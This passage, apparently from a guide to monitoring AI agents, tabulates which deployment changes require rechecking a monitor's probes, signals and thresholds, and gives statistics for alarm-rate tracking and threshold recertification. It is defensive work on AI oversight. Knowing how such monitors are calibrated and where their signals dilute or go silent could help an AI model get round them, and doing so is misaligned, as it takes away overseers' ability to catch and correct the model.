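| Fine-tuning | The direction a probe should read | Probe, then threshold |
| New model | Length of reasoning; information in activations | The whole choice of signals |
| New tool or permission | Direct causes of the target; places for hidden instructions | Causal graph, candidate signals and the choice |
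| New users or repositories | How common each hidden cause is, and so the risk behind a silent signal | Estimated risks, threshold and any dropped signals |
| Longer prompts or tasks | Dilution of the signal; chances for a false alarm | Rule for combining scores, then threshold |
| New reaction to alarms | Which outcomes the team can observe | Training records and random sample |

Some changes go unannounced, so the team should also track how often the monitor raises an alarm. When almost all reviews are harmless, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise about 10 alarms in 200 independent reviews. It would raise 20 or more by chance less than 0.5% of the time. A count that high could come from a real increase in attacks or a harmless change in the team's work, and either is a reason to investigate.

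The team needs new harmless reviews for each recheck. If it certifies thresholds for five candidate sets of signals on the same 59 reviews and keeps the set that looks best, the chance that at least one of the five exceeds its limit can reach 25%. To have 95% confidence in all five at once, the team needs 90 reviews.
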